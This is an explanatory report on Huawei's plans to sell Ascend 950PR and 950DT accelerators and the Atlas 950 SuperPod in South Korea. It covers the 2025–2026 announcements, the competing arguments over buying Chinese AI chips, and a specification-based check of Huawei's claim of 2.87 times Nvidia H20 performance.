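# Huawei's Ascend 950 SuperPods in South Korea

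## What Huawei planned, and what has gone on sale

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, is trying to sell its newest AI chips in South Korea, where the American company Nvidia dominates the market. It is offering the Ascend 950PR and Ascend 950DT chips and the Atlas 950 SuperPod (Huawei writes SuperPoD), which links many Ascend 950 chips so that they work as one computer. The head of Huawei's Korean subsidiary announced the plan in Seoul in December 2025. In July 2026 a Korean newspaper, citing industry sources, reported that Huawei aimed to launch them in the fourth quarter. Reports that sales had begun appeared in the last week of November, but none identified a buyer. It is still unclear whether any Ascend 950 hardware is running in the country.

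Huawei has an established business in Korea, though not in AI chips. It entered the Korean market for 4G mobile equipment in 2013, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (2026). Its Korean subsidiary now has about 220 employees, 방 (2026) reported in *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파"* for the news site ZDNet Korea. Its main customers are telecoms operators, internet companies, banks, schools and hospitals.

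### The chips and the vocabulary

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers, far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's accelerators were developed from graphics chips and are still called GPUs. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units, or NPUs.

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips run examples through a model, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust billions of internal numbers (the weights) to reduce the error. This often takes weeks, with thousands of chips running at once. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer requests.

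Inference has two stages with different bottlenecks. During prefill, the chip can process all the words of the prompt in parallel, so the limit is usually how much arithmetic it can do per second. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can fetch them about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators get more tokens from each fetch by answering many users in one batch, but memory speed usually remains the bottleneck in decode.

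For this reason accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data through very wide connections. US export rules restrict Huawei's access to HBM. Huawei therefore developed its own versions for the Ascend 950, according to *화웨이코리아 "AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대"* (남궁, 2025) in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0.

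The two chips are named for the work they do. PR stands for prefill and recommendation (ranking products, videos or search results for a user), and DT stands for decode and training. Prefill and decode are the two stages of inference, so a company that only wants to run a chatbot might still want both chips. Press accounts usually call them "the inference chip" and "the training chip", which leaves out the DT chip's role in inference.

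FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 8 and 4 bits. A chip can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits, but the results are less precise. Huawei says a cluster of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips delivers up to 1 EFLOPS (a billion billion operations a second) in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). That is roughly a thousand trillion FP8 operations a second per chip, and twice as many in FP4. A speed comparison between two chips is therefore useful only if both figures use the same format.

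The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread them over many chips, which have to pass intermediate results to one another at every step. The links between the chips are called the interconnect. If the links are slow, the chips wait for data and adding more of them helps little. Huawei calls its interconnect UnifiedBus in English and Lingqu in Chinese. Much of the company's case in Korea depends on it, because Huawei concedes that its chip is slower than Nvidia's H200 and proposes to make up the difference by linking thousands of its own chips.

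In South Korea, Huawei's chips are compared with two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the H20. Nvidia developed the H20, a weakened accelerator, for China after US restrictions stopped it from selling stronger ones there. The H200 belongs to the same generation but is much more powerful. A newer generation, Blackwell, has since succeeded it, though some reports call the H200 Nvidia's flagship. The restrictions that led to the H20 do not apply to Korean buyers, who can order Nvidia's stronger products if they can get them in time and afford them.

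### The December 2025 announcement

At the Huawei Day 2025 press conference in Seoul on 26 December 2025, Huawei Korea's chief executive, Balian Wang (Valian in some outlets), said the company would bring AI computing cards and data-centre products to Korea in 2026. The purpose, as reported in English in The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year* (2025), was to give Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia".

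Translations differ slightly on how firm the plan was. The Asia Business Daily reported that Wang planned to "officially launch" the products. Financial News reported that Wang hoped to launch the Ascend 950 series, under the headline *Huawei Considers Launching AI Accelerators in Korea* (2025). Wang gave no month in either account. 남궁 reported that the Korean release would keep pace with Huawei's worldwide supply of the chip. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, had publicly presented the worldwide schedule that September, with the 950PR due in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT at the end of that year (Fortune, 2025).

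Wang also said that Huawei would sell its chips only in clusters, complete with network equipment, storage and software. Nvidia's individual chips are better than Huawei's, but selling complete systems gives Huawei a chance to compete on the parts where a maker of network equipment is strong. Huawei told Financial News that clustering could raise performance, including power efficiency, to levels comparable with Nvidia's.

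Wang, the chief executive, suggested that Huawei could install and service the systems itself because it would deliver them whole. There "may be no need for partner companies for supply and sales", Wang said, adding that Huawei would work out a strategy for integrating and servicing the products directly. This hinted at a small number of large customers, each dealing with Huawei itself.

남궁 reported that Huawei Korea was already discussing the supply of Ascend 950 clusters with several Korean companies, but did not name them. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea* (2025), an English digest of the Korean coverage, attributes the same information to the news agency Yonhap and also mentions a plan to launch in Malaysia in 2026.

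### The July 2026 report

Six months later, on 1 July 2026, ETNews reported that Huawei Korea was drawing up a sales strategy with the aim of launching the Ascend chips and the Atlas 950 SuperPod in the fourth quarter (정, 2026, *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장*). The article attributed its main facts to people in the industry, not to a Huawei announcement. According to those sources, Huawei Korea had signed its distributors, had moved on to technical training and pricing, and was considering a separate brand name for the Korean market. The article gives no reason for the separate name, although it mentions Korean customers' reluctance to adopt Chinese products.

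정 described a joint launch of the 950PR and the 950DT as likely. Huawei had started mass production of the 950PR in April, slightly behind the first-quarter date in Xu's roadmap if "release" and "mass production" refer to the same step. It planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter, so a joint launch in Korea could hardly come sooner. Korean customers would then have to wait at least half a year for the 950PR, which Huawei was already making in volume.

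The July plan differed from what Wang had said in December in two ways. Huawei now intended to offer single chips as well as the full SuperPod, and it would sell through Korean intermediaries. A SuperPod holds up to 8,192 chips, although Tom's Hardware's headline presented that maximum as the number "per deployment". 정 reported that Huawei had picked two intermediaries, including SK Shieldus, a Korean security company that already distributed Huawei products. Tom's Hardware identified the other as Hansol PNS, an IT-services company of the Hansol group, and described both contracts as master distributor agreements. The selection of SK Shieldus is better supported, because TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* (2026) also names it but leaves the second distributor unnamed.

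The reports do not explain the change. Huawei may have found that few Korean companies wanted to start with a whole cluster from a supplier they had never used for this purpose. A distributor can sell a few cards for a trial, sign a contract under Korean law and send its own engineers when something breaks, which suits a cautious buyer better than the December model did. But a Korean company then has to be the named seller, which may cause it commercial and political discomfort.

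According to TrendForce, Huawei Korea planned to present the system as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia, claiming that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the cost. TrendForce also listed expected obstacles, including local sensitivity about Chinese technology and the hardware's power consumption.

The story spread through the English-language trade press within a week, but the extra coverage adds little evidence. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware both retold the ETNews article. The Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes ran its own piece on 3 July, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026), which says Huawei was "reportedly preparing" a launch. The ETNews report carries some weight because it fits Wang's public statement in December and gives details about contracts and training that a newspaper is unlikely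 to get without a source close to the distributors.

### An apparent reversal in September

In mid-September 2026, at its annual conference in Shanghai, Huawei announced that Ascend 950 "supernodes", another English name for SuperPods, had entered commercial use. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as further markets. But on 21 September, Tom's Hardware published *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, in which Shilov (2026) reported that Huawei had put its worldwide launch on hold because it could not meet demand even in China.

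The September report is hard to reconcile with a Korean launch in the fourth quarter, which began less than two weeks later. Huawei could have set aside a small allocation for Korea while postponing its larger effort abroad, or it could have changed its plans again during the autumn. No evidence has emerged for either explanation. The report is still a good reason to check how many chips are involved in any later news from Korea.

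### What "on sale" meant in November 2026

Huawei came closest to a confirmation on 24 November. Winston Jiang, whom 방 describes as the head of Huawei Korea, was speaking about AI agents in industry at a breakfast meeting for chief information officers at a hotel in Seoul's Gangnam district. An audience member asked when Huawei's Ascend chip would come to Korea, and Jiang replied "세일즈중", roughly "sales are under way".

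That was the whole answer, and it is ambiguous. The Korean expression borrows the English word "sales" and can refer to the activity of selling just as easily as to completed transactions, so a company that was still pitching to customers could use it truthfully. The question came from a gathering of people who run computing for Korean companies, and whoever asked it assumed that the chips had not yet arrived.

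Jiang's audience heard about Korean customers for other Huawei products. 방 mentions LG and Samsung as substantial users of Huawei's storage equipment, and Jiang spoke of large-scale use of its power products at Kakao, the internet company. No Korean customer was named for Ascend. There could still be some, since buyers of Chinese AI chips may well prefer to stay anonymous, but a sales executive speaking to prospective customers has good reason to name any customer who has agreed to it.

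Three days later, the Russian technology site iXBT published a stronger claim. *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* ("Huawei has begun selling AI accelerators in South Korea"), written under the pen name Darth Sahara (2026), reports that Huawei had started delivering the 950PR, the 950DT and the Atlas 950 system, moving from preparation to commercial sales. The article credits the news to DigiTimes and gives Huawei Central, a site that follows the company, as its source, so the claim had passed through at least two other outlets before it reached Russian readers.

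The article gives no customer, quantity or delivery date, and includes no statement from Huawei. Its account of the Korean preparations (distributors including SK Shieldus, technical training, pricing, local marketing) repeats what 정 had published in July. Its only new claim is that deliveries have begun, and the Russian word it uses, *поставки*, can mean supply in general as well as the physical arrival of goods.

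A product can be "on sale" in several senses, and the evidence for them is unequal:

| What "on sale" could mean | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei or its distributors are making offers | Jiang's reply in Seoul, as 방 reported it |
| A Korean customer has placed an order | No named customer or contract |
| Hardware has arrived in Korea | Darth Sahara's report, at second hand or further, without quantities |
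| A system is running for a Korean customer | No report |

On a cautious reading, Huawei is actively selling the Ascend 950 in Korea and may have shipped some units. That would meet the fourth-quarter target that industry sources gave in July, since a launch only requires that customers can order. It would not show that anyone has bought a SuperPod, the centrepiece of the plan. A company could test the Ascend 950 with a few cards, and a trial of that size would fit both the November reports and Shilov's account of a shortage.

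### The cloud service is a separate matter

Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China on 30 November, after starting it in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei had announced both dates at the Shanghai conference. The cloud service is a different kind of business from the Korean launch, so its opening overseas is not proof of that launch.

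A cloud customer rents computing time on chips in a data centre that Huawei operates, and sends its data and programs there over the network. It imports no hardware, needs no Korean distributor, and does not have to find electricity and cooling for a cluster. It can stop paying when the job is done. But it depends on Huawei for daily operation, and its data leave its premises.

The service that Huawei described in September uses clusters of 1,024 chips, an eighth of the SuperPod's maximum. Huawei also advertises a five-level recovery mechanism, designed to keep a training run going for 40 days and to restore operation within ten minutes of a failure. Some component fails fairly often in a cluster of that size, and an interruption can erase all the work since the last saved copy of the model. Huawei also promises 20% more tokens per second than its previous generation of infrastructure. All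 of these figures come from Huawei itself.

It is unclear whether Korean customers can use the service. TechNode referred to "overseas customers" without listing countries. Jiang told the Seoul meeting that Huawei Cloud has data centres in 34 countries, but 방's article does not name them. If the service extends to Korea, a Korean company could try the Ascend 950 even if no chips entered the country, and Huawei could count that company as a customer without selling it any hardware.

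## The main views on buying Huawei AI chips in Korea

Huawei presents the Ascend 950 as a way to reduce Korea's dependence on Nvidia, and some commentators welcome it for that reason. Technical sceptics doubt that the hardware would save buyers as much as its price suggests. US officials and security analysts object on legal and strategic grounds, and supporters of Korea's own chip start-ups fear a cheap, far better-funded rival. Huawei has made its case on the record in Seoul. The Korean objections come mostly from unnamed people in the industry, and the American statements mostly concern China policy in general, so their relevance to Korea has to be inferred.

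### Huawei and the case for a second supplier

In *통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략*, an analysis ETNews published alongside its July report, 권 (2026) wrote that Nvidia has 80 to 90% of the AI accelerator market and that its products are expensive and hard to get. A semiconductor industry source told 권 of a spreading fear that companies will fall behind in AI if they can't buy chips quickly.

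Buyers in that position have little bargaining power. A second supplier would help even a company that still buys mostly from Nvidia, because the company could credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere and could keep some work running if a delivery came late. In December 2025, Balian Wang offered Korean companies "a second option", which means only an additional supplier. The argument does not require Huawei to replace Nvidia in Korea.

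Around 2013, when South Korea's three mobile operators were racing to build 4G networks, Huawei offered cheaper equipment than the market leaders, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. 권 recalls that LG Uplus was the first operator to buy it, accepting the security worries to lower its total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus lifetime running costs) and to set itself apart from its competitors. People in the chip industry expect Huawei to repeat the strategy with accelerators, at less than half of Nvidia's price. The natural customer would again be a company that cannot outspend the market leader.

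Huawei can also say that its equipment is already part of Korea's infrastructure. According to 방, Winston Jiang told the Seoul meeting in November 2026 that Huawei was a major supplier of 5G base stations in the Seoul area and that 84% of its Korean subsidiary's staff were local.

Huawei's technical case is based on the system around the chip. A supplier that designs the chips, links, network and storage together can reduce the time that accelerators spend waiting for data, which partly makes up for the 950PR being slower than the H200. Wang went further, saying that Huawei could deliver "higher performance than competitors", Financial News reported. In September 2026 Huawei extended this approach with an architecture meant to connect up to a million processors as one computer. *AI칩 100만개 하나로 묶는다…화웨이, 초대형 컴퓨팅 승부수* (박, 2026) describes this as a strategy of raising the power of the whole system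 instead of competing chip by chip.

Some outside analysts find this approach impressive. *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, by the American research firm Forrester, praised the tight integration of CloudMatrix, an earlier Huawei system with 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 general-purpose processors. It singled out the separation of prefill from decode, which lets operators give each stage its own group of chips, sized to that stage's bottleneck. The praise supports Huawei's general method, but CloudMatrix used an older chip and was about a twentieth the size of the largest Atlas 950 SuperPod.

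Huawei has also responded to concerns about its software. Most AI programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has developed since the 2000s. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which the company promised in 2025 to make open source, so that anyone could read, change and improve the code. "Why keep it hidden?" Eric Xu asked in an interview quoted by IEEE ComSoc, the blog of an engineers' society, arguing that an ecosystem would emerge if enough people used it. Huawei planned to spend 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) a year for five years on this work. TrendForce, citing the Korean coverage, reports that several large technology companies have adopted the 950PR for uses that include running V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A Korean buyer would therefore not be the first to put the chip to serious use.

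Zuhair took a similar view of who would benefit in *Huawei Now Looks to Expand AI Chip Sales Beyond China*, published on the hardware site Wccftech. Zuhair wrote that the offer seemed aimed at customers who could not get Nvidia's hardware, and that Koreans would be getting "cutting-edge technology".

### The technical sceptics

Sceptics first object that Huawei compares the 950PR with the H20, a weakened chip that Korean companies have no reason to buy. As a hypothetical example, if a manufacturer slows a chip to a fifth of its original speed, a rival three times as fast as the slowed version reaches only 60% of the original speed. Korean buyers therefore learn little from a large lead over the H20 without a comparison between the 950PR and the chip they would otherwise have ordered.

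Power and heat are another concern. If each chip does less work, the buyer needs more chips for the same job, along with more electricity, cooling, floor space and cabling. Tom's Hardware, summarising the ETNews report, lists the power and heat of densely packed Chinese chips among the reasons industry observers expect resistance in Korea. Electricity is a recurring cost on top of the low purchase price, so the sceptics want to compare Huawei's systems with Nvidia's on total lifetime cost per unit of work, such as per token produced.

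The price of the hardware does not include the cost of adapting software to it. A company whose programs use CUDA has to adapt them to CANN, check that the results are still correct and find out why some operations run slowly. Engineers who can do this are scarce, and the company has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new model tuned for Nvidia's chips. Huawei says it is making CANN more compatible with CUDA. Sceptics can still doubt that compatibility will be complete, since a program may run on a new chip but perform poorly.

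Differences in technical standards weaken the comparison with LG Uplus. Mobile networks follow international standards, so a subscriber's phone works whichever company built the base station. AI accelerators have no similar standard that lets a program written for one maker's chip run at full speed on another's, so an AI company that changes supplier has to change much more of its own work than LG Uplus did in 2013.

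The last concern is lock-in, when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even on bad terms. 권 warns that supplying whole clusters could lock customers in to Huawei. A company that buys chips, links, network and storage from Huawei, and then adapts its programs to CANN, would have to replace nearly all of it to leave. It would depend on Huawei instead of Nvidia, unless it maintained two sets of software to avoid depending on either.

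Huawei now offers single chips as well as complete systems, which partly answers this objection because customers can begin with a small trial. But Huawei relies on large clusters to make up for the weakness of its individual chips, and a few cards cannot do that. A small trial could show whether a company's software runs on the 950PR, but it would reveal little about whether thousands of the chips can match an Nvidia cluster.

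### US officials and security analysts

The legal objection is that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export controls, even outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs those controls, warned companies of this in May 2025. The controls can cover goods made abroad with American technology, and someone who knowingly uses goods made in breach of them can also be liable. A large Korean electronics or internet company could be fined, and because it needs American chips, software and customers, it could also lose far more by offending US regulators than it would save on accelerators.

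The strategic objection would remain even if lawyers cleared every purchase. An AI cluster processes a company's documents, its customers' questions and often the company's own trained models. The supplier provides software updates, spare parts and engineers who may need access to the machines. Security analysts worry that China could use the supplier's role to obtain data, or could withhold support during a crisis. They point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that it would spy for the Chinese government. The objection is strongest against Wang's original plan, under which Huawei itself might have serviced the clusters. Selling through Korean distributors would put a local company between Huawei and the customer, but that company would still depend on Huawei for updates and parts.

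Senior American figures have argued for restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to America's technological lead over China, which "has to be sustained", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, said in a policy statement on 27 July, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* contrasts this statement with Nvidia's position.

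Neither Rubio nor Amodei was speaking about Korean purchases, but their policy would still affect Korea. Huawei needs manufacturing equipment to make its chips, and a shortage of equipment would leave it with fewer to sell there. People who hold this view also have a reason to oppose the sales themselves, because orders from a rich, technically advanced US ally would bring Huawei revenue and experience and help it win customers elsewhere.

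Supporters of a second supplier can argue that a country running all its AI on American chips also depends on decisions made in Washington, which has changed its chip export rules several times. Security analysts would answer that the United States is Korea's military ally and China is not, so the two kinds of dependence carry different risks. Weighing those risks is largely a political judgement that a comparison of chips cannot settle.

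### Nvidia's argument about ceding markets

Nvidia also wants to keep Huawei from winning foreign customers, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that US restrictions on sales to China create the competitor they are meant to hold back.

According to this argument, if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and other local makers, which gives Huawei a large home market without its strongest competitor. Huawei can use the revenue to expand production, improve its software and establish its own technical standards, and then sell its products abroad. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang said on an earnings call in 2025, ABC News reported. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, he compared the danger to "the same mistake we made with 5G", according to EconoTimes.

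Huang offers Nvidia's history in China as evidence for the first step. He told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure repeated in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Korea would be an example of the last step. Zuhair made that connection after Wang's announcement, writing that Huang's warning about an AI version of the "Belt & Road", China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, appeared to be coming true.

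New US rules in November 2026 gave the argument new relevance. They limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and overseas data centres, and are pushing those companies towards Chinese alternatives, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Some members of the Trump administration share Huang's view. Nvidia has a clear financial interest in it, since Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. The company's conduct has been less consistent than his argument. During the 11 days in November between his resignation and his return, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

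Critics reply that selling advanced chips to China would speed up Chinese AI development, whatever it did to Huawei's market share. They can also question whether American policy is what protects Huawei at home. Beijing was already encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips when President Trump allowed sales of the H200, and Nvidia has reported that Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling all the H200s it had US licences to sell. If Beijing would have reserved the market for Huawei anyway, easing the American rules would do less to slow Huawei's expansion abroad than Huang suggests.

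His argument may also be misleading about timing. A closed Chinese market gives Huawei money to expand but also more Chinese orders to fill, and while chips are scarce, those orders compete with Korean ones. US restrictions could therefore keep Huawei's chips out of Korea for a year or two but make the company a stronger exporter later.

### Supporters of Korean-made accelerators

Some people think Korea should make its own accelerators rather than choose between Nvidia's and Huawei's. Korea is one of the world's leading producers of memory chips but is weak in designing processors. *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025), from the research arm of the Korean accounting firm Samil PwC, puts the country's share of the world's fabless industry (companies that design chips but have others manufacture them) at only about 1%, and calls this a cause for alarm. Nvidia is a fabless company, and its rise shows how much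 of the profit from AI can go to the chip designer.

Korea's hopes for its own AI chips rest largely on start-ups. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Companies Valued Over 1 Trillion Won Shine Among Global AI Powerhouses* lists FuriosaAI, Rebellions and DeepX, and notes that US restrictions on GPU exports have led countries to foster their own chipmakers. Rebellions names Nvidia as its competitor and wants to succeed in overseas markets within five years, according to BizHankook's *AI Semiconductor Unicorn Rebellions*.

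The fear is that Huawei would take customers from Korean chip start-ups before those companies are established. A company must spend heavily on designing an advanced chip and writing its software before it sells any, and it recovers that money by selling in volume. Early customers also find faults, adapt their programs to the chip and give later buyers confidence. A start-up that loses its first large orders to Huawei's cheaper chips loses both the revenue and this help, and may run out of money before it can finish a better second product.

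Huawei has far more resources than its Korean competitors. According to 방, Jiang told the Seoul meeting that Huawei had spent about $18 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Korean industry, mostly start-ups, has reason to feel threatened by Huawei's volume of supply and mature software.

Huawei may threaten South Korean AI chip start-ups more than it threatens Nvidia. Buyers who need the fastest chips, or who already depend on CUDA, will probably stay with Nvidia, so the start-ups have to look for customers who want cheaper chips or more economical inference. Rebellions sells its chips on performance per dollar and per watt, according to IEEE ComSoc's *South Korean startup Rebellions to use open source software*. Huawei is courting many of the same customers. Korean companies that want only one alternative to Nvidia would have to choose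 between Huawei and Rebellions.

Because Huawei sells complete infrastructure, 남궁 expected it to compete directly with the main Korean companies in the data-centre market. Korean memory makers could also lose revenue. SK hynix supplies components to Nvidia, so part of what Koreans spend on Nvidia's accelerators goes to a Korean company. Huawei uses its own high-bandwidth memory, so less of the money spent on Ascend chips would probably return to Korea.

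Buyers can fairly reply that Rebellions and its peers concentrate on inference, and that a company that has to train a large model now cannot wait for them to develop a suitable system. Asking that company to refuse a cheaper foreign product also makes it pay for national industrial policy. Supporters of domestic chips would say that Korea as a whole gains from having its own designers, even though no single buyer gains enough to pay for them. That argument supports public help for the start-ups at least as much as it supports keeping Huawei out.

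### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about priorities, such as how much a company should pay to avoid relying on China. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **Speed.** Is the 950PR really nearly three times as fast as the H20, on what kind of work, and how does it compare with the Nvidia chips that Koreans can buy?
2. **Cluster size.** Can thousands of linked Ascend chips make up for the weakness of each one, and does that help a customer who needs far fewer than 8,192?
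3. **Cost.** How much of the claimed saving is left after electricity, cooling and the work of adapting software?
4. **Supply.** Can Huawei make enough chips to serve Korea while Chinese customers are still waiting for theirs?
5. **US export rules.** Could a Korean company break the law by buying or using an Ascend 950, and how likely is Washington to act?
6. **Alliance and trade.** What pressure have the United States and China put on Korean companies over Huawei, and how have those companies reacted?
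7. **Demand.** Have Korean companies ordered the chips, and have local chipmakers lost business to Huawei or changed their plans because of it?

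## Whether the Ascend 950PR is nearly three times as fast as Nvidia's H20

The 950PR's specified peak arithmetic rate is nearly three times the H20's, and Huawei's figure of 2.87 appears to be this ratio. But the 950PR's memory is less than half as fast as the H20's, so it should produce text more slowly when serving a small number of users. Nobody seems to have published a test that ran the same model on both chips.

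### Where the figure comes from

The comparison dates from 20 March 2026, when Huawei launched the Atlas 350 at a partner conference in Shenzhen. The Atlas 350 is an accelerator card, a circuit board that plugs into a server, and carries one 950PR. Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend computing business, said the card delivered 1.56 petaflops (1,560 trillion operations a second) in FP4, roughly 2.8 times the H20, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gave a more exact figure of 2.87 times.

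Both accounts use the ratio to compare peak arithmetic speed, the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Engineers can calculate this rate from the chip's design without running a model. Neither account mentions a model, prompt length, number of users or tester, details that a report of a real inference test would include.

The wording had changed by the time the claim was made in Korea. In March, TrendForce cited a Chinese article that credited the chip with nearly three times the H20's "single-card compute power". In July, TrendForce and Tom's Hardware reported the Korean claim as 2.87 times the H20's inference performance. A buyer would naturally take that to mean a chatbot could serve nearly three times as many people, or answer each one nearly three times as fast. It is unclear whether Huawei Korea, its distributors or the press changed the wording.

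One figure from the launch is for a specific task. The Chinese hardware site Mydrivers, which TrendForce also cites, reported that the 950PR could speed up multimodal generation, such as producing images or video, by up to 60% compared with the H20. That would make it 1.6 times as fast, and "up to" suggests a best case.

### Reproducing 2.87 from the specifications

The table below gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. It includes FP16, an older 16-bit format that many models still use. It also includes Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 as an example of what a Korean company can order today.

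| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 600 W |
| Ascend 950PR, faster version | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 650E server | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 14.5 kW for a server of eight |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | no native support | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
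| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | no native support | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | about 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,000 W |

The table's 950PR figures come from Huawei's specifications, and its 950DT figures are one-eighth of the totals Huawei publishes for an eight-chip server. The H200 figures come from Nvidia, and the H20 figures are those the trade press has reported since the chip appeared. Nvidia often advertises rates twice as high, but these apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, so the table omits them.

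Huawei sells several versions of each chip, and some fall short of the specifications it announced. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, September 2025) announced 144 GB of memory for the 950DT, but the product pages for the eight-chip server and a 64-chip Huawei cabinet both list 96 GB. The chips in the cabinet also do about 14% more arithmetic per second than those in the server. A Korean buyer quoted a price for "a 950DT" or "a 950PR" therefore needs to ask which version the price covers.

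Zhang's comparison was in FP4, but the H20 has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, so Tom's Hardware concluded that nobody could verify the number. An H20 can store a model's weights in 4 bits, but it has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying them. The Atlas 350's FP4 rate is 5.3 times the H20's FP8 rate, and its FP8 rate is 2.72 times the H20's.

Dividing the card's FP16 rate by the H20's gives 425 ÷ 148 = 2.87. No other pairing of their arithmetic rates gives that number. The most likely explanation is that someone at Huawei divided the FP16 rates and the result then circulated beside the higher FP4 figure. The launch reports do not show how Huawei calculated the ratio, so this is an inference. If it is right, the claim is accurate for peak FP16 arithmetic and does not apply to FP4.

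### Why one ratio cannot describe inference

Prefill and decode, the two stages of inference, use different parts of the chip, so their results can differ widely. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 70 GB and fits on any chip in the table.

During prefill, the chip does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter for each token of the prompt. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations. Dividing that by the FP8 rate gives the shortest possible prefill time. Real systems take longer, partly because the calculation leaves out the work of relating the tokens to one another.

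For decode with a single user, the ceiling in steps per second is the memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB.

| Chip | Shortest prefill time, 10,000 tokens | Most decode steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 1.7 seconds | 20 |
| Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 650E server | 1.7 seconds | 57 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.7 seconds | 57 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.7 seconds | 69 |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.3 seconds | 114 |

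The Atlas 350 processes the prompt 2.7 times as fast as the H20, but the H20 generates the answer 2.9 times as fast. For one user with a short question and a long answer, the H20 would be faster by about the margin Huawei claims for its own chip. The faster version of the 950PR reaches 23 steps per second, which doesn't change the comparison much.

Huawei deliberately gave the 950PR a cheaper kind of memory because, Xu explained, prefill and recommendation need a lot of parallel computing but less memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the older Ascend 910C's memory bandwidth as 3.2 TB/s, twice that of even the faster version of the 950PR. Huawei intends the 950DT for decode, and at 4.0 TB/s that chip only matches the H20. A company that follows Huawei's design would use both chips, so the fair comparison would be a mix of 950PRs and 950DTs against an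 Nvidia system that costs the same.

Storing the weights in FP4 cuts a 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB, as a Chinese article cited by TrendForce points out, and so doubles the number of decode steps per second. But an H20 that stores its weights in 4 bits also reads half as much data, so FP4 storage doesn't increase the 950PR's advantage in decode. Native FP4 does give the 950PR a larger advantage in prefill, up to the factor of 5.3 calculated above, provided that the model still gives good answers at that precision.

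### What batching changes

When operators batch requests, reading the weights takes no longer than it does for one user, but the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users. Above some batch size, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading and limits the chip's speed.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users, when it produces some 2,100 tokens a second in total. More users don't raise that total. The Atlas 350 produces less than the H20 until roughly 106 users, but its total can keep rising to about 5,700 tokens a second at about 287 users, 2.7 times the H20's maximum.

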